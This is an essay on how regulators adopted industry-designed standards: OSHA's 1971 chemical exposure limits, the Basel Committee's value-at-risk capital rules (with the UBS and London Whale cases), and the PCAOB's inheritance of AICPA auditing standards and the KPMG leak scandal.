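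Some of the limits were badly wrong. The 1968 values were based mostly on the risk of poisoning, with little weight given to cancer. The 1971 table allowed vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics, at up to 500 parts per million (ppm). In 1974 the public learned that three workers at a B. F. Goodrich plant had died of a liver cancer that the chemical causes. OSHA then cut the limit to 1 ppm, despite the plastics industry's dire warnings about the economic consequences.

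In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem found that unpublished communications from companies had played an important part in setting the limits for 104 substances. For 15 of these, ACGIH's documentation cited nothing else. They asked for copies of the unpublished material and mostly failed to get them. They also found that, from 1970, employees of Dow and DuPont served as consultants to the committee and took the main responsibility for the limits on their own companies' chemicals.

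In *Threshold Limit Values: A More Balanced Appraisal* (1990), ACGIH disputed the criticism. Its position has some merit. The consultants had no vote, and the maker of a chemical may hold the only records of workers exposed to it, so a committee that refused company data would sometimes have had no evidence. The count of 104 also can't be read as a share of the legal limits, because ACGIH had added and revised many values since 1968. Still, no outsider can check a limit that rests on a private letter, and this matters much more once the limit is law.

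ACGIH has also said that its values are expert opinions about health, take no account of cost or feasibility, and should not become legal limits until a regulator has considered such factors. Section 6(a) had allowed OSHA to adopt the values without that review.

### Why the limits froze

After the two years ran out, OSHA had to use the ordinary procedure in section 6(b) to change anything. It must publish a proposal, accept comments for 30 days and hold a hearing if someone objects and asks for one. For a toxic substance, it must choose the limit that best protects workers over a whole working life "to the extent feasible", and courts can examine its evidence. If nobody requests a hearing, the statute's deadlines allow about 14 months, even with an advisory committee. But NACOSH found in 2000 that a new standard took ten years on average.

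In 1971, for example, OSHA adopted ANSI's benzene limit of 10 ppm. The agency lowered it to 1 ppm in 1978, but in 1980 the Supreme Court set the new limit aside because OSHA had not first shown that exposure at the old level posed a significant risk. OSHA gathered the evidence and issued the 1 ppm limit again in 1987.

In January 1989 the agency tried to update the whole table at once. It lowered the limits for 212 substances and added limits for 164 that had none, relying heavily on ACGIH's newer values. It estimated that the change would prevent almost 700 deaths a year and cost industry about $790 million a year. Companies challenged some of the limits as too strict, while the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, challenged others as too weak.

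A federal appeals court struck down the entire rule in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992). The judges accepted that OSHA could handle many substances in one proceeding, but they required it to support each limit separately. OSHA had to show that existing exposures to the substance posed a significant risk, that the new limit would reduce it, and that the affected industries could comply. For most of the substances, OSHA had described the health effects without estimating the risk, and it had assessed feasibility only for broad sectors of industry. The agency went back to the 1971 limits.

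The ruling is a reasonable reading of section 6(b), but the outcome is perverse. The old limits would also have failed the court's test, but they stayed in force because they were never subject to it. Updating them one at a time was not a realistic alternative. If OSHA ran ten proceedings at once and each took ten years, it would finish one a year and need 376 years to cover the substances in the 1989 changes.

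In 2001, OSHA reported that 1971 exposure limits for more than 400 substances were still in effect. Since then it has completed major new exposure rules for only three hazards: hexavalent chromium (2006), silica (2016) and beryllium (2017). Probably close to 400 of the 1971 limits therefore remain in effect in 2026. OSHA acknowledges that many of its limits are outdated and don't adequately protect workers.

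### Toluene: 200 parts per million or 20

The legal limit for toluene, a solvent in paints and glues, is still the 200 ppm that OSHA took from a 1967 ANSI standard. ACGIH has recommended 20 ppm since the 2000s, citing damage to vision and a risk of miscarriage.

Suppose that a worker spends two hours at 250 ppm, four hours at 150 ppm and two hours at 50 ppm. The average over the shift is

(2 × 250 + 4 × 150 + 2 × 50) / 8 = 150 ppm.

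This is lawful, although it is seven and a half times ACGIH's value. At 200 ppm, a cubic metre of air holds about 0.75 grams of toluene, so a person who breathes ten cubic metres during a shift inhales about 7.5 grams, compared with 0.75 grams at 20 ppm.

ACGIH does not consider cost, so the tenfold gap does not prove that the legal limit should be 20 ppm. But California's workplace regulator has set a limit of 10 ppm, which suggests that a limit far below 200 ppm is feasible. The 1989 rule would have set the limit at 100 ppm.

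### Who may publish a standard that is law

In 1978, OSHA reviewed its rules and found that a rule on railings cited outside documents, some of them out of date and no longer available. Employers had to comply with documents they might be unable to obtain. More often, a cited document is available, but only from the private body that owns the copyright.

The 2002 ruling in *Veeck*, the case of the Texas activist, left unclear whether standards that a regulation merely cites keep their copyright. In 2013 three standards bodies, including ASTM and the National Fire Protection Association, sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that had posted hundreds of such standards online.

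In 2020, while that case was pending, the Supreme Court ruled for the same organisation in a dispute with the state of Georgia. It held that officials who make law cannot hold copyright in what they write as part of that job. The ruling didn't settle the pending case, because the members of a private committee are not lawmakers.

In September 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington decided *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* on a narrower ground. It held that posting a standard incorporated into a regulation, without charge and to inform people what the law is, counts as "fair use", an exception to copyright. It did not say that such a standard loses its copyright. Public.Resource.Org had copied whole documents, but each was law in its entirety. The organisation did not win the right to post standards that no regulation had incorporated.

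The law on commercial copying is less settled. In October 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to order UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online, to take down ASTM standards while ASTM's lawsuit continued. Standards bodies have meanwhile asked Congress to pass the Pro Codes Act, which would let them keep their copyright in standards incorporated into law if they made the text free to read online. The bill won a majority in the House of Representatives in July 2024 but fell short of the two thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. Its sponsors introduced it again in 2025.

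The standards bodies mainly argue that sales pay for their work. Most of the experts on their committees are volunteers, but staff, meetings and regular revisions cost money. If sales collapsed, the money would have to come from government or from higher fees for participants. Higher fees would favour large companies and make capture more likely.

The evidence that free access causes such a collapse is weak so far. The appeals court noted that Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for about 15 years, yet the three bodies had produced no economic analysis showing harm, and ASTM's sales had risen. One likely reason is that engineers buy the current edition, while regulations often cite an old one. The argument that free access causes harm would be stronger for a body whose newest edition quickly becomes law, since a free copy could then replace the edition its customers buy.

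## Bank risk models: regulators adopt the measure banks designed

OSHA took its rules from private bodies and then had its own inspectors apply them. In 1996 bank supervisors went a step further. They borrowed a method of measuring risk and let each bank apply it to itself. How much capital a bank needed for its trading then depended on a number that its own staff calculated. (Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.)

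The measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is $5 million, it should lose more than $5 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, warns against reading VaR as the worst possible loss. VaR is a threshold and doesn't measure how far losses can exceed it.

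A bank calculates VaR in three steps:

1. It estimates from past data how much interest rates, share prices and other market prices move, and how far they move together.
2. It "maps" its positions, which means working out how the value of each one depends on those prices.
3. It combines the two into a range of possible profits and losses, and reads off the loss at the chosen percentile.

### From J.P. Morgan to the Basel Committee

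In October 1994, J.P. Morgan's risk management group published its internal method as RiskMetrics. According to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and a free data set of volatilities and correlations in roughly twenty markets. There was little standardisation among banks at the time, and RiskMetrics became the benchmark.

Meanwhile, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, was trying to write a capital rule for trading losses. Its 1988 accord had no explicit charge for falls in market prices. In April 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula. The industry asked to use its own models instead, and in April 1995 the Committee offered that as an alternative. The Committee settled the details in January 1996, as its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate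 market risks* (1996) describes.

The Committee can't make law, so each country had to adopt the amendment itself. American agencies adopted it in a joint rule that September, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996). A chapter of Bahrain's rulebook, *Use of 'Backtesting' in Conjunction with the Internal Models Approach*, relies on the Committee's guidance for testing models.

Regulators seem to have picked up the method through consultation. Banks commented on two rounds of proposals, and the Committee based its test of the models on one that many banks already used. There is much less evidence that staff moved from banks to regulators. The Committee's members were senior officials of central banks and supervisory authorities, and its papers on the amendment do not mention recruits from the banks. In the best-documented move, J.P. Morgan spun off its RiskMetrics department in 1998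 as a separate company with 23 founding employees. Like OSHA, the supervisors apparently adopted a method without hiring its designers.

### What the supervisors added

A bank using its own model had to calculate VaR every day at 99% confidence, for a price movement over ten trading days, using at least a year of data. Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the preceding sixty business days.

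Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee kept it, replying that large price movements happen more often than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. But a multiplier only scales up the model's output, so if a model estimates a position's risk as near zero, the multiplied figure is also near zero.

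The banks won some other arguments. The Committee let them count the benefit of diversifying across shares, currencies, interest rates and commodities, which its 1995 draft had not allowed. It was more cautious about risks specific to one issuer, such as a default, because banks had offered little evidence that their models captured these for debt securities. It set a floor for this part of the charge at half of what the standard formula would give. Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 24 A* describes the amendment that removed the floor, and the notes to a later American rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines*, date that amendment to 1997.

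The Committee also changed how much history the models had to use. RiskMetrics gave the most weight to recent days, and with its daily decay factor of 0.94, the last 20 trading days carried about 70% of the total weight. The Committee insisted on an effective period of at least a year because its tests suggested that this made VaR more consistent between banks with the same positions. It acknowledged that a longer period makes VaR respond more slowly when markets change. Jorion shows this for American shares, where from mid-2007 a one-year average consistently gave a lower volatility estimate than an average with the 0.94 factor.

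Supervisors checked these models by "backtesting", which compares a model's forecasts with what then happened. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counts its "exceptions", the days on which it lost more than its one-day VaR, over roughly the last 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, with no penalty. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier normally rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to four almost automatically.

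The test has limited power to distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year. A model whose VaR covers only 98% of days should have twice as many exceptions, but it still has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. A lower cut-off would catch more bad models but also penalize more good ones, so the Committee created a middle zone where the bank bears the burden of proof.

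### A worked example

Suppose a bank holds a $100 million portfolio whose value has a daily volatility (standard deviation) of 1%, or $1 million. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, 99% of days will be better than a loss of 2.33 standard deviations, so

one-day VaR = 2.33 × $1 million = $2.33 million.

The rule requires a ten-day figure. If each day's movement is independent of the last, volatility grows with the square root of time:

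ten-day VaR = $2.33 million × √10 ≈ $7.37 million.

If VaR has been steady for sixty days, the capital charge is 3 × $7.37 million, or about $22.1 million. The next table shows how exceptions raise the charge. The last column gives the chance that an accurate model would produce at least that many exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital charge | Chance with an accurate model |
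|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | $22.1 million | – |
| 5 | 3.40 | $25.1 million | 10.8% |
| 6 | 3.50 | $25.8 million | 4.1% |
| 7 | 3.65 | $26.9 million | 1.4% |
| 8 | 3.75 | $27.6 million | 0.4% |
| 9 | 3.85 | $28.4 million | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | $29.5 million | under 0.1% |

Suppose the bank's model estimates volatility at 0.8% when it is actually 1%. The charge drops to $17.7 million. Losses should then exceed the forecast on about eight days a year, and eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75, which brings the charge back to $22.1 million. The Committee chose the multiplier increases to have roughly this effect.

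The penalty can't offset large understatements of risk, because the multiplier can rise by at most a third. A bank that reports less than three quarters of its true VaR therefore holds too little capital even in the red zone. Only the supervisor's discretion can correct that, by demanding a better model or rejecting the old one. The penalty also comes late, because the exceptions have to happen first.

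### The case for the banks' models

The Committee's choice looks better when compared with the alternatives. Before the amendment, its accord did not explicitly require banks to hold capital against trading risk. The 1993 formula would have added that requirement, but it measured risk crudely, by adding up fixed charges for different kinds of position.

If a bank holds two uncorrelated positions of $50 million, each with a daily volatility of 1%, each position has a standard deviation of $0.5 million, and together they have one of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ $0.71 million. Simple addition gives $1 million, the same as for a bank that put all $100 million in one market. A formula like this gives banks no reason to diversify and encourages them to choose the riskiest asset that carries a given charge.

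The Committee knew that its backtest was imperfect, but preferred it to relying purely on judgement or having no incentives. In *Panel Discussion*, a set of comments on the amendment, one contributor thought the Committee was probably right not to try to define a "good" model, since few hard rules exist for estimating risk. The contributor was less happy with the backtest, which treats a year as 250 independent experiments even though bad days in real markets tend to come together.

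The defence is convincing as a comparison of two ways to measure risk, but weaker as an argument for letting the models set capital almost alone. The Committee could have kept the cruder formula as a minimum for the whole charge, and its later reforms did something close to that.

### UBS: 29 exceptions in a year

UBS, the Swiss bank, reported 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. Credit Suisse had seven in the same quarter. Jorion counts 29 at UBS for all of 2007, when an accurate model should have produced two or three, and concludes that the bank's risk management system was flawed.

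UBS's lack of exceptions from 1999 to 2006 should also have been a warning. An accurate 99% model would have produced about 20 over that period, and if trading days were independent, the chance of having none was about one in 500 million. Probably either UBS's VaR was too high for its ordinary trading or fee income was hiding some of the losses, a distortion the Committee had warned about in 1996. But the backtest penalised banks only for having too many exceptions, so UBS's model kept a perfect record even though it was plainly miscalibrated.

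The largest losses came from a position that looked almost riskless. UBS packaged mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), sold the riskier slices to investors and kept many of the safest, known as "super senior", which had AAA ratings. It held $50 billion of them just before the crisis. Jorion explains that UBS mapped AAA slices like these to the yields of ordinary AAA corporate bonds, which behave very differently. A super senior slice loses almost nothing while mortgage defaults are few, then loses value quickly once enough borrowers default together. House prices rose throughout the period the data covered, so past prices gave no sign of this.

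UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, roughly half of it on super senior CDOs, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). The commission, which supervised the bank, found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bonuses. They had trusted the bank's risk controls and kept adding super senior CDOs in the second quarter of 2007. UBS's own inquiry called its investment bank's dependence on VaR "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

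The commission also admitted that supervisors had failed to recognise the danger in time. This is a serious drawback of adopting a measure that firms designed and letting them run it. If a supervisor's main figure for a bank's risk comes from the bank, both are likely to miss the same things. The exceptions did expose the failure, and few rules adopted from industry come with such a clear test. But the exceptions came in the same quarter that UBS discovered the extent of its exposure, too late to prevent the losses.

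### J.P. Morgan changes the model

UBS appears to have believed its numbers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) found that staff at JPMorgan Chase, the bank that had published RiskMetrics, had manipulated risk models to downplay the danger of the trades known as the "London Whale". The bank's Chief Investment Office managed $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out, and in 2012 its London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default.

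In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit on four days in a row. On 30 January it switched to a new model, which appeared to halve VaR immediately, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a case study of the affair. The bank later found that staff had not implemented the new model properly and went back to the old one. In a passage of the Senate report reproduced by Common Dreams (2013), the subcommittee says the bank adopted the new model hurriedly, after analysts had decided that the existing one was too conservative. It also says the office then used the new model to take more risk.

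The old model may have been too conservative. Banks have good reasons to improve their models, and the 1996 rule was meant to encourage them to do so. But the timing was suspicious, and the lower figure let the traders expand a position they should have been reducing. The subcommittee recommended, among other things, that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk.

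This VaR limit was internal, and the bank measured it at 95% confidence, so the breach did not itself affect required capital. However, the office was also under orders to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which regulators base capital requirements. *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit* treats the capital measures as central to the affair. The CRM, or comprehensive risk measure, is a charge that supervisors added after the 2008 crisis for certain credit derivatives. The Senate report has a section on how the office gamed it.

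Outsiders learned about the switch late. JPMorgan told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had no duty to disclose the change before May because it had reversed the change by then, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*. Later in 2012, its investment bank took over most of the portfolio and changed the model again, which cut the estimated risk by 24%, to $115 million, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. A firm that designs the measure used to limit its own risk may always be tempted to revise it when the limit becomes restrictive, which is also a worry about the danger thresholds AI companies set for themselves.

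### Three repairs

The Committee made its first repair in 2009, when it introduced stressed VaR. A bank runs its current portfolio through a year of severe market stress, such as 2008, and adds the result to the ordinary charge. If the $100 million portfolio would have had a daily volatility of 3% in the stressed year, the extra charge is 3 × $22.1 million = $66.3 million, and the total is $88.4 million. This prevents a few calm years from shrinking a bank's capital. It does less to correct a bad mapping, because if a bank treats a CDO as a corporate bond, the stressed figure will reflect a bad year for corporate bonds rather than for CDOs.

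The second repair replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond a chosen threshold. Suppose two portfolios each have 25 bad days in 1,000. The first loses $2 million on each bad day, while the second loses $2 million on 24 of them and $102 million on the other. Both have a 99% VaR of $2 million. Expected shortfall at 97.5% confidence averages all 25 bad days, which gives $2 million for the first portfolio and (24 × 2 + 102) / 25 = $6 million for the second.

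The change from VaR at 99% to expected shortfall at 97.5% stops traders from hiding a rare, disastrous loss just beyond the 99% threshold, provided the model includes that loss. When losses are normally distributed, the change makes almost no difference, because the two measures are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations respectively.

The third repair was to approve models one trading desk at a time. Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* explains that the Committee also revised the standard formula so that it could serve as a credible fallback and as a floor under the modelled charge. A desk must pass a "profit and loss attribution test", which compares the gains and losses in its risk model with those produced by the desk's own pricing. A desk that fails must use the standard formula. A test like this might have exposed UBS's mapping once CDO prices began to move,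 though probably not while they were stable.

### Where adoption stands in 2026

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision adopted expected shortfall and desk-level approval in January 2016 and finished revising them in 2019. Members agreed to apply the new rules by January 2022, then moved the deadline to January 2023. The Committee's rulebook has shown the new version, including its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, as effective since 2022. Canada and Japan had put the reforms into force by mid-2024, but the EU, Britain and the United States had not.

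The EU postponed its version twice, until 1 January 2027, and then softened it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), dated 4 June, retains the attribution test only for monitoring, so a desk that fails it can keep using its model. It also reduces the number of observed prices a bank needs to model a risk, and lets banks calculate the modelled charge weekly instead of daily. Until the end of 2029, a bank whose requirement would rise can apply a multiplier that offsets the increase.

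The Commission said this was needed for fair competition with foreign banks, and pointed out that desks had failed the attribution test for reasons that did not necessarily reflect bad models. Parliament and the Council had a period to object, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. AFME (2026), the lobby group for Europe's wholesale banks, welcomed the multiplier. Britain plans to apply the standard formula from 2027. Central Banking's *BoE delays implementing new market risk framework until 2028* reports that the Bank of England has postponed the stricter rules for internal models.

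American rules still use VaR. In March 2026 the agencies proposed to replace it with expected shortfall (Orrick, 2026) and to approve models separately for each trading desk (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). The proposal had no start date, and Bautzer and Wilkes (*One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026) reported that banks' risk teams would struggle to secure resources without one.

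The campaign group Better Markets has sued the Federal Reserve and its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, alleging that Bowman met secretly with the heads of Wall Street banks to manipulate the proposed bank capital rules. In November, the Fed asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). Bowman has told a House committee that the Fed expects to finish the rules soon (Capital, *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*).

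The European Commission describes banks' use of internal models under the new standard as "very limited" worldwide so far, and says that this has held back the outside data services banks need to show that a risk can be modelled. The industry lobbied in 1993 to avoid the supervisors' formula, but models now face stricter tests and the formula is more sensitive to risk, so many banks may decide that their own models are no longer worth the effort.

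## Company audits: a new regulator inherits the profession's rules and staff

In 2002 Congress created a regulator for company auditors, which took over the profession's rulebook. It also hired some of the people who had worked on those rules, unlike OSHA and, apparently, the bank supervisors.

A financial audit is an outside check on a company's accounts. Managers prepare the accounts, and an accounting firm gathers evidence about whether they are accurate. The firm's staff might count the stock in a warehouse or ask a bank how much money the company keeps there. They can't check every transaction, so they have to judge how much evidence is enough. The firm then publishes an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture.

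### The client pays the auditor

Companies pay their own auditors, although investors are the main people who rely on the audits. An auditor who rejects a doubtful figure may lose the client.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit firm expects $20 million in future profit from a client and has a 25% chance of losing the client if it rejects a disputed figure. Rejecting the figure then costs the firm $5 million on average. If the firm accepts the figure and someone later exposes the error, it will lose $100 million through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. With a 2% chance of exposure, accepting the figure costs $2 million on average, so a firm that cared only about money would accept it. With a 10% chance, accepting it costs $10 million on average, so the firm does better by rejecting it.

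A regulator's inspections can make bad audits more likely to be exposed, but they don't remove the auditor's conflict of interest. They also deter much less if an audit firm can tell in advance which audits the inspectors will review. Boiler insurers had better incentives than an auditor or an outside assessor whom an AI developer pays, because the insurers had to pay for explosions.

### Self-regulation until Enron

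Before 2002 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a professional association, wrote the auditing standards. Its standards board had issued 101 statements, after discussing them in public meetings and publishing drafts, according to a regulatory release reprinted in AICPA (2004). The profession's rules already had considerable legal force because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted a public company's accounts only if the auditor reported following these standards.

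Audit firms also checked each other. Members of the AICPA's section for firms with public clients had to undergo "peer review", in which one accounting firm examines another's work and quality controls. The SEC's *Opening Statement on Auditing Standards and Rules* (August 2024) describes relations between standard-setters and audit firms in that period as "too clubby".

Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001, and WorldCom, a telephone company, followed in July 2002. Both had published badly misleading accounts audited by the same large firm, Arthur Andersen. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within days of WorldCom's bankruptcy.

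### What Congress created

The act established the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC's supervision. The board registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and punishes violations, as its chairman explained in *Testimony Concerning the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (McDonough, 2003). A firm that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can lose its registration, which it needs to audit public companies. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the rest at least every three years.

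Public companies pay most of the board's costs, so it doesn't depend on money from the firms it inspects. In its first year, the 1,000 largest companies paid about 87% of the fees. The act also put a committee of independent directors in charge of choosing the auditor and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients, but the client still pays for the audit.

Congress required that exactly two of the board's five members be current or former certified public accountants. James Doty, a former chairman, objected that this leaves the profession "one vote away from domination", according to *Captured*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Doty argued that members could get accounting expertise from the staff instead. That would limit the profession's influence less than it seems, because many of the staff also came from the profession.

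### Standards in "disappearing ink"

The act allowed the board to leave standard-setting to an outside body. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, the board declined because it did not want to appear to hand its authority back to the profession. The AICPA still hoped to keep the role, and on 18 March 2003 it released a draft standard on companies' internal controls. The SEC's acting chief accountant replied that the draft would come too late for the board's initial standards (Day 2003, *Letter from Acting SEC Chief Accountant to Audit + Attest Standards/AICPA*). After about 26 April, any new standard would have to go through rulemaking by the board and the SEC.

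The board had opened only in January and had no standards of its own. In April it adopted the AICPA's auditing standards as they stood on the 16th of that month, along with rules on quality control, ethics, independence and "attestation" (reports on matters other than the accounts). As with OSHA in 1971, Congress had allowed it to bypass the usual rulemaking procedure.

The board adopted the auditing standards in full but only some of the AICPA's rules for member firms. It kept the requirement that a second partner review each audit, but dropped the requirements to belong to the AICPA, pay dues and submit to peer review. It also dropped a clause that let an AICPA committee excuse small firms from the second partner's review, and planned to consider such requests itself. These changes moved power from the association to the regulator but left the daily work of an audit much the same.

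The AICPA owned the copyright in its standards, as ASTM does in its own, but signed a contract that let the board publish them free online. Each standard carried the AICPA's copyright notice until the board amended it. The contract avoided the kind of lawsuit that standards bodies later brought over standards used in federal regulations.

Dan Goelzer, a founding member of the PCAOB, described the borrowed standards as "written in disappearing ink" in the board's *Statement on the Adoption of Interim Auditing Standards*. The board put a "T", for temporary, after the number of each rule that adopted them. It promised to review every standard and then keep, change or repeal it, but set no date for any standard to lapse.

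In 2015 the PCAOB removed the "T" and the word "Interim" from the main rule, but the rule still required auditors to follow the AICPA's statements as they stood in April 2003 wherever the board had not replaced them. Most of the interim standards remained in 2022, according to a speech quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB 'Up to the Task' of Updating Standards, Tougher Enforcement*.

The board's first major standard of its own, Auditing Standard No. 2, probably contributed to the delay. It covered auditors' checks on internal controls, and companies complained that it led to excessive work and cost more than it was worth. The board replaced it with a shorter version after three years. By then, according to the SEC Historical Society, the broad political support that followed Enron had weakened.

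Several of the oldest rules went only recently:

- In 2023 the board replaced the standard on confirmation, the practice of checking a balance directly with a bank or customer. The AICPA had written it in 1991, and nobody had substantially updated it since, as CPA Practice Advisor (2023) reported.
- In 2024 the board adopted AS 1000, which replaces the inherited standards on an auditor's basic principles and responsibilities, according to the Federal Register (2024).
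- The inherited quality-control standards are due to give way to a new standard, QC 1000, on 15 December 2026, after 23 years and eight months. An inherited ethics rule on integrity and objectivity is due to go on the same day.

The PCAOB adopted QC 1000 in May 2024 but then postponed it. In September 2026 it relaxed the standard, removing a requirement for an external quality-control function and cutting the time that firms must keep the relevant documents from seven years to five (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved these changes on 2 November, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

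Other inherited standards remain in force largely as the board adopted them. According to the PCAOB's *Interim Standards*, they include auditing standards on particular accounts and special topics, the attestation standards, and rules on ethics and independence. The staff are still working out which to keep.

Adopting the profession's rules in 2003 was sensible because auditors needed some set of standards that spring, and the PCAOB still considers many of the underlying ideas sound. The mistake was to rely on a promise to review the rules without setting an expiry date. The AICPA has kept updating its own standards, which still govern audits of private companies, so some of those audits may follow newer rules than audits of listed companies. The PCAOB had much more freedom than OSHA to replace old rules.

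### Who could do the work

On 17 April 2003 the board named Douglas Carmichael its first chief auditor. Carmichael was an accounting professor at Baruch College in New York and had earlier been the AICPA's vice president for standard-setting. His deputy, Thomas Ray, was a partner at KPMG who had directed the AICPA's audit and attest standards. Ray became chief auditor three years later. Other early recruits came from the AICPA, Ernst & Young, the SEC and a technical publisher.

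Despite his background, Carmichael wanted standards with "specific imperatives" instead of the old lists of best practices, so that the board could hold auditors to account. The board also spent hundreds of hours defining "must", "should" and "should consider", the kind of wording over which OSHA had lost in court.

The board had 21 inspectors by September 2003. In 2025 it had 480, who averaged 22 years of professional experience, including ten in public accounting, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Amerikaanse accountancytoezichthouder laat zich niet zonder slag of stoot opheffen* (2025). POGO examined LinkedIn profiles in November 2019 and found that a large percentage of the board's employees had worked at one of the "Big Four" audit firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers).

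It would be hard to recruit inspectors from outside the audit firms. An inspector reviews a finished audit's file and decides whether the evidence supported the opinion. At a bank, this can mean judging how the auditors tested the value of thousands of loans. People mostly learn to do this by auditing large companies, and the Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. The board's enforcement division had more choice, because government lawyers and accountants already investigate and prove violations. Its first director had been a federal prosecutor, and most of the core team came from SEC enforcement.

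### When inspectors join audit firms

Staff also move from the board to the firms. In *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022) used a large sample of publicly available CVs to compare each large firm's hiring of former PCAOB employees with its inspection results before and after. Firms hired more of these people after reports that listed more deficiencies. Those that hired more went on to have fewer deficiencies, but only after the year in which the recruits arrived.

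The delay fits better with recruits gradually changing how a firm works than with a rebound. A firm that has had an unusually bad year will probably do better in the next one whether or not it hires anybody, but much of that improvement should appear immediately. The link between hiring and improvement is still only a correlation, since a firm that hires inspectors after a bad report probably also spends more on training and supervision.

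Recruits from the PCAOB could also help a firm pass inspections without making its audits more reliable, so the researchers looked at audit quality as well as deficiency counts. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires by improving audit quality* presents the result as a real improvement. If so, the revolving door benefits the public by carrying the regulator's knowledge into the firms. But this doesn't show that inspectors were just as strict while they hoped for a job offer.

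George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) reports that large firms have hired more and more of the board's employees, especially since 2010.

### KPMG gets the list of inspections

KPMG had a strong motive to recruit from the PCAOB, whose inspectors had found deficiencies in nearly half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2013. The SEC alleged in *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* that Brian Sweet, a supervisor at the board, downloaded confidential inspection materials before leaving for a job at KPMG. It also alleged that Cynthia Holder, an inspector, kept giving Sweet access to such materials and then joined the firm too, and that a third employee, Jeffrey Wada, leaked plans for forthcoming inspections to Holder while seeking a job at KPMG.

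Holder's leaks began in 2015, according to International Tax Review's *KPMG US settles PCAOB case for $50 million*. The board discovered the scheme in February 2017, and KPMG dismissed the employees involved a month later. The penalties took another five years:

- In January 2018 the authorities charged six people.
- In 2019 a New York jury convicted two former PCAOB and KPMG officials, one of whom received a one-year prison sentence, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB fines former KPMG vice chair $100K*.
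- In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) states that the firm had altered past audit work after receiving the stolen information. The settlement also covered cheating by KPMG staff on internal training exams.
- In April 2022 the PCAOB (2022) fined Scott Marcello, KPMG's former vice chair of audit, $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved. This was its largest penalty for an individual in a settled case.

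Altering the file of a finished audit may improve the inspection result, but it doesn't help investors who have already relied on the opinion. If nobody had discovered the scheme, KPMG might have looked like a good example of the pattern that Hendricks and colleagues found, in which a firm gets a bad report, hires people from the regulator and then gets better results. This is a reason to distrust any measure of audit quality that relies on inspection results alone.

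### The attempt to abolish the board

In 2025 Republicans in the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. Erica Williams, then the board's chair, had argued that the SEC would need years to rebuild the inspection programme. The board inspected firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, often under agreements that would not transfer automatically, and its specialist staff would be almost impossible to move. Williams was defending her own organisation, but the shortage of qualified inspectors makes her argument credible.

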